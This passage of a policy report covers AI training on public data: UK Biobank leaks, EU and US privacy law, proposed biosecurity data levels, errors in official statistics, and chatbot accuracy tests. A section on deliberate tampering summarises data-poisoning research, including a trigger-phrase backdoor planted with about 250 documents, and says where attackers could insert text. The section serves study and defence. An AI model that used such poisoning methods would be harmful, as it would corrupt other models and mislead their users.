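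Older copies are harder to control. From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers normally downloaded the data to their own computers and promised to delete it when their project ended. Those with projects under way in 2024 could keep their copies until the project's three-year term ran out. The committee wants UK Biobank to confirm that researchers have deleted their copies, and to audit some of them.

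The *Guardian* reported in March 2026 that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data on the public web dozens of times, usually by uploading it to GitHub with their code. The Slop News, a minor website that summarised the investigation, says that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 takedown notices in the second half of 2025 and that some files contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. AI developers routinely train on material from GitHub, so some of this data could have entered a training set, though there is no public evidence that it did.

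UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data offered on Xianyu, but its committee acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify this independently. UK Biobank also says it knows of no case in which someone re-identified a volunteer without that volunteer's help. This is weak reassurance, because someone who identified a volunteer for a bad purpose would have no reason to report it. The committee found a "lack of hard evidence" on the risk of re-identification and recommended outside research that takes future AI models into account.

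By November UK Biobank planned to reopen in stages. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that it will check the identity, qualifications and data-handling ability of researchers and their institutions, monitor them more actively and punish violations more firmly. It will also check what leaves the platform, first by hand and then with software due in early 2027. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues that approving an applicant is not enough without continued oversight of what happens to the data. Secure environments like this one are an important part of governments' data-sharing plans, but the April leak shows that they need to check outputs as well as applicants.

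### What European law allows now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even on public websites. The UK has its own version, which governs Foresight and UK Biobank, so changes to the EU law would not directly affect either.

The GDPR rule at issue in the Foresight dispute was purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. Scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. A university studying disease can rely on this more easily than a company building a general chatbot.

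Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone who appears in a web crawl. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest instead. To do so, a developer must have a lawful and genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. For example, a developer that wants to train on an official register of company directors would have to explain why it needs their names, and could strengthen its case by removing their home addresses first. Using health data or other sensitive categories of data requires a specific exception in addition to a legal basis.

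The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, but only case by case. One factor is what people could reasonably expect when their data became public. In May 2025 a German appeal court refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

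The Board also considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data, which some developers deny on the grounds that a model consists only of numbers. In the Board's view, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting or otherwise obtaining the personal data of people in the training set, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. The evidence on memorisation therefore has legal consequences. A regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model.

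### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The EU has already adopted the part that delays deadlines in the AI Act, but it is still negotiating the privacy part. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the text in detail.

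| Issue | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Possible under legitimate interest, but contested | A new article confirms that legitimate interest can apply to AI | Keeps the idea, and mentions safeguards and the right to object |
| Health and other sensitive data | Needs a specific exception | New exception for traces left in training data | Exception only for incidental traces, which the company must delete if it can |
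| Pseudonymised data | Often personal data, depending on who holds it | A narrower definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, but a separate article covers pseudonymised data |

If a company cannot remove traces of sensitive data from its training set, the Council's text requires it to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The provision would not allow a company to collect health records deliberately, so it would not legalise a commercial version of Foresight.

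White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in EU institutions, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council rejected the new wording but kept part of its effect. Under the Council's proposed Article 25a, pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it.

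If a hospital sells coded patient records to an AI company that cannot work out who the patients are, the GDPR would not govern the company's use of the records for training. The GDPR applies again if the company passes the records to somebody who can identify the patients. It is hard to decide whether a company can do so. A large AI developer may hold a copy of much of the public web, including voter lists, news reports and social media posts, which make re-identification possible. Records that are anonymous to a small laboratory may therefore not be anonymous to that developer. The Council wants the European Data Protection Board to explain how organisations should pseudonymise data in practice.

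None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, and it expects to do so in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In early October, its political groups still disagreed widely (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's reported objections were more about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment than about AI training.

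The Omnibus would also merge the EU's rules on reusing public-sector data into another law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) that this could weaken purpose limitation.

### The American exemption

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. State laws fill some of the gap but often exempt information that is already public. California's main privacy act excludes information that the government has lawfully released and much of what people have made public themselves. If a developer trained on a copied voter list, the voters would therefore probably have no right under that act to object or to have their data deleted, though the developer might break a separate rule on how people may use the list.

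Courts have also been fairly permissive about how companies collect public data. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court concluded that copying public profiles probably does not violate the main federal law against hacking, because no password protects them. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, from ITIF, the think tank that runs the Center for Data Innovation, describes the American approach as "gates up", meaning that anyone may collect what the owner has not locked. One exception is Illinois, which requires consent before a company collects someone's faceprint or voiceprint.

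### Should companies be free to train on public personal data?

The Center for Data Innovation argues that governments should regulate what a model reveals and leave its training data largely alone. Its director, Daniel Castro, points out that a model trained only on licensed archives would be weak on informal language, regional dialects and niche subjects. Removing one person's influence from a finished model is also very difficult, as the unlearning experiment on British welfare pages suggested. Castro therefore proposes a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to developers that respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal data before training and describe their data in general terms.

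Castro also warns that strict rules will push development abroad. He cites a count of notable models from a single year, in which American organisations produced 40, Chinese ones 15 and EU ones 3. This is weak evidence about privacy law, because American companies also have far more money and computing power. Castro says only that access to data may be one of several causes. ITIF receives funding from large technology companies, which would benefit from the safe harbour.

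The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, makes the opposite case. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". The text would apply to people who have never used an AI company's products, and to posts they wrote decades ago for a different purpose. noyb also disputes the economic argument, saying that looser rules could widen the gap between Google and Meta, which already hold enormous amounts of personal data, and European competitors, which do not.

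noyb says that the Council's text would make AI training automatically lawful. KIberblick reads it differently: the company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights, because that test is part of legitimate interest. On this reading, the new article would mostly settle that AI development can count as a legitimate interest, which many regulators already accept. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the added safeguards change little. The right to object, for instance, already exists in the GDPR.

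The two sides also have different kinds of data in mind. noyb's strongest examples are private chats and old social media posts, written by people who had no reason to expect this use, while Castro's include government statistics and public records. The Council's text covers both kinds, but a rule that suits a register of company directors may be bad for someone's messages from 2009.

Regulating outputs would help stop models from revealing phone numbers and medical details they have memorised. It would do less to protect public records such as voters' addresses, because Castro's proposed ban covers only "non-public personal information". It would also do nothing about the training sets themselves, since anyone who downloads CommonPool can look at the passports in it without using a model. Filtering the data before training would reduce both problems, though CommonPool's software missed 102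 million faces.

People whose details are in a public record get little practical control from either the safe harbour or the right to object. Under the safe harbour, a website's owner decides whether to opt out, so a voter in Florida would depend on whoever runs the site that copied the list. Under European law, the voter could object directly, but would first have to know that a company had the data. The training summaries that the AI Act requires would not help, because nobody can look up a person in them.

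## Can open biological data make a model dangerous?

Data about a virus usually identifies nobody, so privacy law does not apply to it, but it could still help someone harm people. Biologists call such data "dual-use" because measurements that help a vaccine developer could also help somebody make a disease worse. Scientists published each dataset for research, and most are harmless on their own. The newer concern is that a model trained on many of them could learn what makes a pathogen dangerous and apply it to designs no scientist has recorded.

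The concern is mostly about specialised models such as Evo 2, which is trained on DNA. These models are more likely to extend what an expert can do, whereas a chatbot might help a beginner. In a New York Times article (2026), the biosecurity researcher Moritz Hanke gave the hypothetical example of a future user asking such a model for a more transmissible or more lethal influenza virus.

### Sequences and measurements of function

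A sequence is the string of letters in a virus's genome or in one of its proteins. It does not show what the virus does to a person. Functional data comes from experiments that measure what a virus does, such as which species it can infect. When a dataset pairs many variants of a virus with a measured result for each, a model can learn how changes in the sequence affect the result.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that functional data matters more for dangerous capabilities than genome data does. How easily a virus spreads, or how ill it makes people, depends on complicated and variable processes in cells and whole bodies. These traits are hard to predict from the genome alone, so a model probably needs examples of them.

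The argument is plausible but largely untested, as its proponents acknowledge. They point out that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus survives and reproduces) from sequences alone. Evo 2 can likewise separate harmful from harmless mutations in a human gene without any experimental labels. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, though, and some of those cause only mild illness, so sequences may contain less information about severity than about survival. If models trained on sequences can predict severity too, restricting only functional data would achieve little.

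### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers planned to let anyone download the model, so they excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. The data did include genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report three checks on whether the exclusion worked in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The first used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss, and the unlearning experiment on British welfare pages manipulated that same loss. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that predicts each letter correctly with certainty has a perplexity of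 1. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded viruses, meaning it predicted their genomes poorly.

The second check compared the model's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. The researchers found no correlation. On bacterial and human proteins, the same method was competitive with the best protein models, so the weakness was specific to the excluded subject. In the third check, testers tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, and the results were "effectively random".

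These results are good evidence that the choice of training data affects what a biological model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a similar result for ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. But all these tests measure prediction and generation on a computer, not how much a model trained on the missing data would help someone make a working pathogen. Later work also questions how durable the effects of excluding data are.

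Even when excluding data works, it can remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the page for an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, describes the method as reducing dangerous abilities while leaving desirable ones intact. That is true of Evo 2's work on human genes, but less so for virologists. Predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity can help people update a vaccine or defeat one, so a developer cannot remove only the harmful use. The loss could also affect doctors who use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells and plant scientists who study viruses that destroy crops.

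Commercial developers also have a competitive reason not to exclude data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the main option is to leave out large amounts of data, while the most competitive models use everything available. A company that voluntarily excludes data may therefore end up with a weaker product than a rival that does not.

### The proposed biosecurity data levels

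In early 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments control the riskiest data before it reaches developers, instead of leaving each developer to decide what to exclude. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) outlines the idea, and the longer paper on dual-use pathogen data gives the details. Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both papers and also worked on Evo 2.

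The proposal followed a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. The smaller group designed the levels to put that principle into practice, and the researchers who endorsed it may not support every detail of them.

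There are five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), and each adds controls to the one below. Despite the similar name, they do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Data covered | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
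| BDL-2 | Functional data, such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Functional data, such as how easily a virus spreads or how severe the disease is, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, within a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, within a secure environment |

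The secure environments would work like those for health records. Approved researchers would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too. The UK Biobank leak shows how much the security of such environments depends on checking the results.

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the rules, and the scientist leading a project would use them to classify the project's data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Unlike many American research rules, the Board's rules would also bind companies and laboratories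 that receive no government money.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board partly because NIH, which has run much of the existing oversight, also funds the research. They also criticise earlier policies for relying on vague tests, such as whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could easily classify the same dataset differently.

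The proposal would leave the "vast majority" of biological data unrestricted. According to the interview page with Pannu, an estimated 1% would be restricted. That figure seems to refer to data that links pathogens to their properties, so it may not include the plain sequences in level 1. It is also a poor guide to the burden on scientists, because a small share of all biological data could be most of what a virology laboratory produces.

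### Would the levels slow down public-health research?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how the proposal would have worked in the last pandemic. In January 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers began work within days. The proposal would normally place a new coronavirus genome at level 1 or higher, and measurements of how the virus evades immunity at level 3 or 4.

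Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This answers much of the objection, but somebody must first recognise the outbreak, and its significance is least clear in the earliest days. The blog post therefore calls for exceptions that take effect quickly. Vaccine developers in 2020 also relied on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses, which an exception for the new virus alone would not have opened. Scientists could still have used that research if they were approved quickly.

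Existing systems give some reason to worry about delays. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposal includes a guaranteed timeline but does not specify its length. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so under the proposal Congress would fund a shared one that small laboratories could use.

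Another drawback of an outbreak exception is that it would permanently release data about the viruses that had just proved most dangerous, since nobody can reliably withdraw data once it is public. That may well be worth it in a pandemic, when the benefit is immediate and large, but it limits how much protection the levels can provide over several decades.

### Data already released, and other countries

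The levels would apply only to new data. Public archives have been accumulating pathogen data for decades, and researchers around the world hold copies. This weakens the case for level 1 in particular, since new virus sequences would join a large collection that stays open. The case is stronger for levels 3 and 4, because much of the most informative data may not exist yet. Functional data comes from experiments that are expensive and require expertise, and scientists are rapidly getting better at collecting it in bulk.

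Enforcement would also have to be international, because if one country restricted a dataset and another published an equivalent one, developers everywhere could use the open version. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to cooperate because none benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. This expectation is optimistic, since a government may also want its own scientists to have data that foreign rivals lack.

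Some datasets would remain hidden even under an agreement. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, warns that outsiders cannot easily assess what a model might learn from private or state-controlled data. A government with its own secret programme would not need to download data, so data levels would mainly hinder individuals, small groups and companies that lack the laboratories to make their own measurements.

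### How much would a dangerous model add?

Experts who could build a biological weapon already have textbooks, published papers and laboratory experience. A model's design would still be only a prediction. Someone would have to physically make and test it, and it might not work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes reviewing risky models before training, but it acknowledges that most biological AI models so far pose no substantial risk.

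Experts are nonetheless worried. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy, 76% of whom called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern. That figure does not measure what any model can do. Stronger evidence is that researchers have used Evo models to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are no threat to people, but they show that AI can be used to design a whole virus.

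None of this shows how much a model trained on the restricted data would help an attacker. The case for controls rests instead on the scale of a possible pandemic and the fact that open data cannot be recalled. On those grounds, restricting a small amount of new level 4 data is easier to justify than restricting sequences of every virus that infects a plant or animal. A trial could start with the top levels while researchers train otherwise identical models with and without each type of data to measure how much it contributes.

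Governments could control the models instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a January 2026 proposal from NTI, an American security non-profit, to grade access to biological AI tools by risk. Unlike the data levels, NTI's approach can cover a tool trained on old data, but it works less well for models that people have already downloaded.

### Rules adopted by late 2026

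The United States has not adopted the data levels. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, along with most life-science research involving "countries of concern". The ban covers projects that plan to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The policy prohibits purely computational work, including training a model that could design such an agent, only if it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

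The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy does tell research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, which could affect some pathogen data. But it sets no levels and does not identify the datasets it covers. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

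A second American policy, dated 5 November 2026, covers the step where a design becomes physical material. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence ordered. These checks could stop a dangerous order regardless of the data used to train the model behind it. The policy places no duties on model developers as such, and the US standards agency NIST has warned that current screening tools might miss some new designs made with AI.

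Other American plans would make more biological data available to AI. A Senate bill would have NIST set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for training. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the White House's Genesis Mission aims to build AI systems trained on huge scientific datasets. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats. The laboratory does not restrict access to pathogen data.

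## What happens when public data is wrong, missing or tampered with?

Public data that is wrong, or has become outdated since a developer copied it, is a more common danger than the accurate data that worries biosecurity researchers. A publisher can correct a table in minutes, but the correction does not reach copies in web archives and training sets, or models already trained on the data. Errors can also arise after publication, when somebody copies a table without its notes or a chatbot looks up the wrong data series.

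### Figures that go out of date

In early July 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It revised the figure to 14,000 in August and to a loss of 13,000 in September. Such revisions are routine, because some employers reply late to the bureau's survey. But news reports from July 2025 still give the first figure, and a model trained on them may repeat it.

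Some economic data series are revised much more often than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, found that American statisticians revised each monthly jobs figure 12.9 times on average and each GDP figure 10.3 times. They revised each unemployment rate fewer than two times, and their changes to consumer price inflation were negligible.

Models tend to blend the first estimates of official statistics with later revisions. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. Its answers on unemployment and inflation were mostly close to the actual figures, but its answers on GDP growth missed many of the short-term swings. The GDP answers also mixed first estimates with later revisions, whichever the researchers requested. Training text often includes a growth rate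 without identifying the version, so the model has little basis for telling them apart.

A developer's stated cutoff date, after which a model should have no information, is only a rough guide to what the model retains. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about American prices, interest rates and company shares. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing for facts dated after mid-2021. It still chose answers that claimed knowledge for facts dated up to early 2023.

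GPT-5, by contrast, understated its knowledge. It chose the right value for 76% of the hard-to-guess facts but claimed to know the answer to only 38% of all the questions. Users therefore cannot rely on a model's self-reported knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add newer text at different stages of training.

Withdrawn sources can also remain in use. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction. The OECD article suggests that discontinued statistical series may persist in the same way.

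### Tables that lose their definitions

A correct number can still produce a wrong answer if the user does not know what it measures. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested chatbots on two datasets for the US General Services Administration. One was PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC publishes these estimates two years after collecting the data, so the 2024 release describes 2022. Chatbots asked about 2022 typically looked in the 2022 release, which describes an earlier year.

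PLACES also has two figures for many measures, one of them adjusted for age. In Wayne County, Michigan, 19.4% of adults were food insecure in 2022, meaning roughly that they could not count on having enough to eat. The age-adjusted figure, which is what the rate would be if the county had a standard mix of ages, was 20.3%. A food bank planning for local demand needs the unadjusted figure, while a researcher comparing counties needs the adjusted one. If someone copies either figure under the heading "food insecurity, 2022", the next user cannot tell which it is.

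### People whom the data misses

Some official figures contain errors from the start. After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau surveyed households again to check how many people it had missed or counted twice. It estimated that the census had undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99%, Black residents by 3.30% and American Indians on reservations by 5.64%, and had overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.64%.

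An undercount distorts any rate that uses the population as its base. Suppose a town has 10,000 Hispanic residents, 100 of whom have a disease, and the census counts only 9,501 of the 10,000. The true rate is 1.00%, but the official figures give 100 ÷ 9,501, or 1.05%. A model that reproduces the census perfectly will reproduce this error too. The Census Bureau published its estimates of the undercount separately and did not change the census counts, so someone who downloads only the counts gets no warning.

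Britain's unemployment figures rely on a household survey whose response rate fell to about 17% in 2023. The statistics office suspended the survey's main estimates that October. When it resumed them in early 2024, it labelled them "official statistics in development" to warn users that they were less reliable than usual. The label is easily lost when the figures are copied, and without it they look as reliable as those from ten years earlier.

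Countries with less money for statistics have larger gaps in their public data. Nigeria held its last census in 2006, so its recent population figures are projections. People may also get worse answers from AI models because of the language they use. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on questions about Nigeria in five languages, and their accuracy varied with the language even though the correct answer, usually an official figure, was the same.

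### Datasets that governments withdraw or change

At the end of January 2025, American federal agencies took down web pages to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. The *New York Times* counted more than 8,000 removed pages across more than a dozen government websites. The CDC also removed datasets, including a long-running survey of teenagers' health and an index of the communities that would need the most help in a disaster. The number of datasets listed on Data.gov fell by about 2,000 in the same weeks, but this is a poor measure of deletion because entries also leave the catalogue for routine reasons.

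The health agencies later restored much of the material they had removed. On 11 February a federal judge ordered them to restore pages and datasets that doctors used, and in July the same judge ruled the removals unlawful. In September the health department settled another lawsuit by agreeing to restore more than 100 further pages and resources. Some restored pages carry a notice that the administration rejects their statements about gender.

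Other losses have lasted longer. The Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, a map that combined data on pollution and poverty, and volunteers rebuilt it from saved copies. In May 2025 the weather agency NOAA stopped updating its record of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. The non-profit Climate Central revived it that October.

Archivists can save old data but cannot continue a series that a government has ended. In September 2025, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual report on household food security, which went back to the 1990s. Because of the government shutdown that autumn, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not survey households in October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month and cannot produce one now. Any rate a chatbot gives for that month is either fabricated or from an unofficial source.

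Changes to data are harder to notice than removals. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared archived and current versions of 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified between late January and late March. They found substantial wording changes in 114. Agencies had replaced the word "gender" with "sex" in 106 of these, and had recorded the change in only 15. If a survey asked people for their gender, a column now headed "sex" misdescribes their answers, even if the numbers are unchanged. A developer who downloaded the file in 2024 would therefore train on a different description of the same data from one who downloaded it in 2025.

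Several groups had already made copies. Harvard Law School's library released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov, about 16 terabytes. Its digital signatures let users check whether anyone has altered the files since. Where the catalogue linked to a web page or an interactive database instead of a file, the archive may not include the data. The End of Term Web Archive, run by libraries and the Internet Archive, saves federal websites at each change of president. The Data Rescue Project keeps a list of what volunteers have saved and where it is.

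### Deliberate tampering

In data poisoning, someone plants false or malicious text where a developer is likely to collect it for training. Two 2025 studies measured how little text this takes.

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues put medical misinformation into copies of The Pile, a 2020 training corpus, and trained models on the altered copies. In one test they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The resulting model gave harmful answers 4.8% more often than a clean one. The poisoned models did as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Software that compared the models' answers with a database of established medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful passages.

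Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and other organisations, studied a different kind of attack, in which documents planted in the training data teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appears. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the training set.

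The 250-document gibberish attack used a rare phrase that clean text does not contradict. A false unemployment rate would compete with many copies of the true one, so 250 documents might not be enough to change a model's answers about unemployment. An obscure statistic would probably be easier to corrupt because it has fewer correct copies.

Neither study tested government data. An attacker can try to poison a web crawl by publishing a new page or editing an open one, but altering a table on a statistics office's website requires a break-in or an insider's help. Alber and colleagues found that about 27% of the mentions of medical topics in The Pile were in parts open to this kind of attack, such as web pages. Most of the others were in more closely controlled collections, such as biomedical papers.

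Government websites publish some material that outsiders write and officials may not have checked, including patent applications, company filings and public comments on proposed rules. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects accepts reports from anyone. Someone could also upload an altered table to a dataset-sharing site under its original name. A developer can guard against this by downloading the table from its original publisher or by checking the copy against the publisher's digital signature, if there is one.

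### How accurate are chatbots on public services and official statistics?

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), by the Open Data Institute and American researchers, is the largest recent test of language models' answers about public services. The researchers used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and 500 to each of four OpenAI models that were harder for them to access.

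Their scoring software splits each answer into separate claims and asks another model whether the expected answer supports each one. Precision is the share of claims that it supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has five facts, and the chatbot makes eight claims, four of which are supported by the expected answer. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is 0.62. The other four claims may be false, or true but absent from the expected answer, so a score of 0.62 does not mean 38% of the chatbot's answer is wrong.

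Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they may be too high. Claude could score 0.87 only if the judging model accepted at least 77% of the claims in Claude's average answer. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims per question than the expected answers, which average only 500 characters. If an expected answer contained ten facts, Claude's answer would contain about 27 claims, and the judging model would have found support for about 20 of them in those ten facts.

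The scores also varied widely from question to question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and a minority were poor. Users get little warning of the poor ones, because no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions when it had no examples to follow.

Some of the errors could cost people money. According to the Open Data Institute, a small Llama model wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

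Chatbots have done much worse on statistics. In *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) warn of "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". They asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*. The table below shows the results, as reported in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), alongside those of the federal pilot. Each request covered 56 growth rates, and the percentages presumably count individual rates, since 34% of ten tables is not a whole number.

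| Test | Sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tebrake and colleagues: repeated requests in one conversation | 10 requests | 34% |
| Tebrake and colleagues: a new conversation each time | 10 requests | 17% |
| Tebrake and colleagues: with the IMF report loaded | 5 requests | 14% |
| Mendoza and colleagues: looking up health figures | 6 questions, 10 times each, 2 chatbots | About 2% |
| Mendoza and colleagues: looking up federal spending | 6 questions, 10 times each, 2 chatbots | 0% |
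| Mendoza and colleagues: explaining how the health data is made | 6 questions, 10 times each, 2 chatbots | 93% and 88% |

In the federal pilot, ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials on the health figures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in 63%. Both explained the methods well, probably because the CDC describes them on ordinary web pages. When the researchers pasted the relevant database record into the question, ChatGPT read the figure correctly almost every time, so its main difficulty was finding the data. The IMF result suggests that a whole report helps much less than the right record.

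A smaller British test also produced plausible errors. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that a specialist group of the Market Research Society asked several chatbots about the UK's GDP in 1973. According to the society, all the answers were within a believable range, but few were right and none were "repeatedly right".

These percentages apply to chatbots from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones that search the web more thoroughly probably do better. The percentages are most useful for comparing tasks. For example, the same chatbots could explain a dataset's methods but could not find its numbers.

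### What AI-ready publication requires

AI-ready data has the format, documentation and provenance that a machine needs to use it correctly. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) group the requirements under four headings: technical format, the quality of the data and its descriptions, organisation, and legal and ethical compliance. In practice, each dataset should have a named owner, an update schedule, a record of changes and a note of known biases, including who is missing from the data.

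The guidelines include a checklist for teams that build AI systems. Its items include whether the team understands what every field in a table means and whether it can reconstruct its training datasets exactly. A developer that can reconstruct its datasets could find out which of its models had used a figure that the publisher later withdrew.

The guidelines also distinguish between uses. Summary tables are often good enough for looking up answers, but training a predictive model usually requires detailed records, because averages hide the variation the model has to learn. Detailed records about people also carry the greatest privacy risk.

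The US Department of Commerce, whose agencies include the Census Bureau and NOAA, issued similar guidance in January 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data*. It covers documentation, formats, distribution, licensing and data quality. Its main point is that agencies have written their documentation for people and now need to make it usable by software too. For example, a program that downloads only the data file will not have the separate PDF that explains the abbreviations.

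The Wayne County figure shows what this involves. A bare data file might contain only "Wayne, 2022, 19.4". An AI-ready version would attach the following:

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | 19.4% of adults | Reading it as a share of households |
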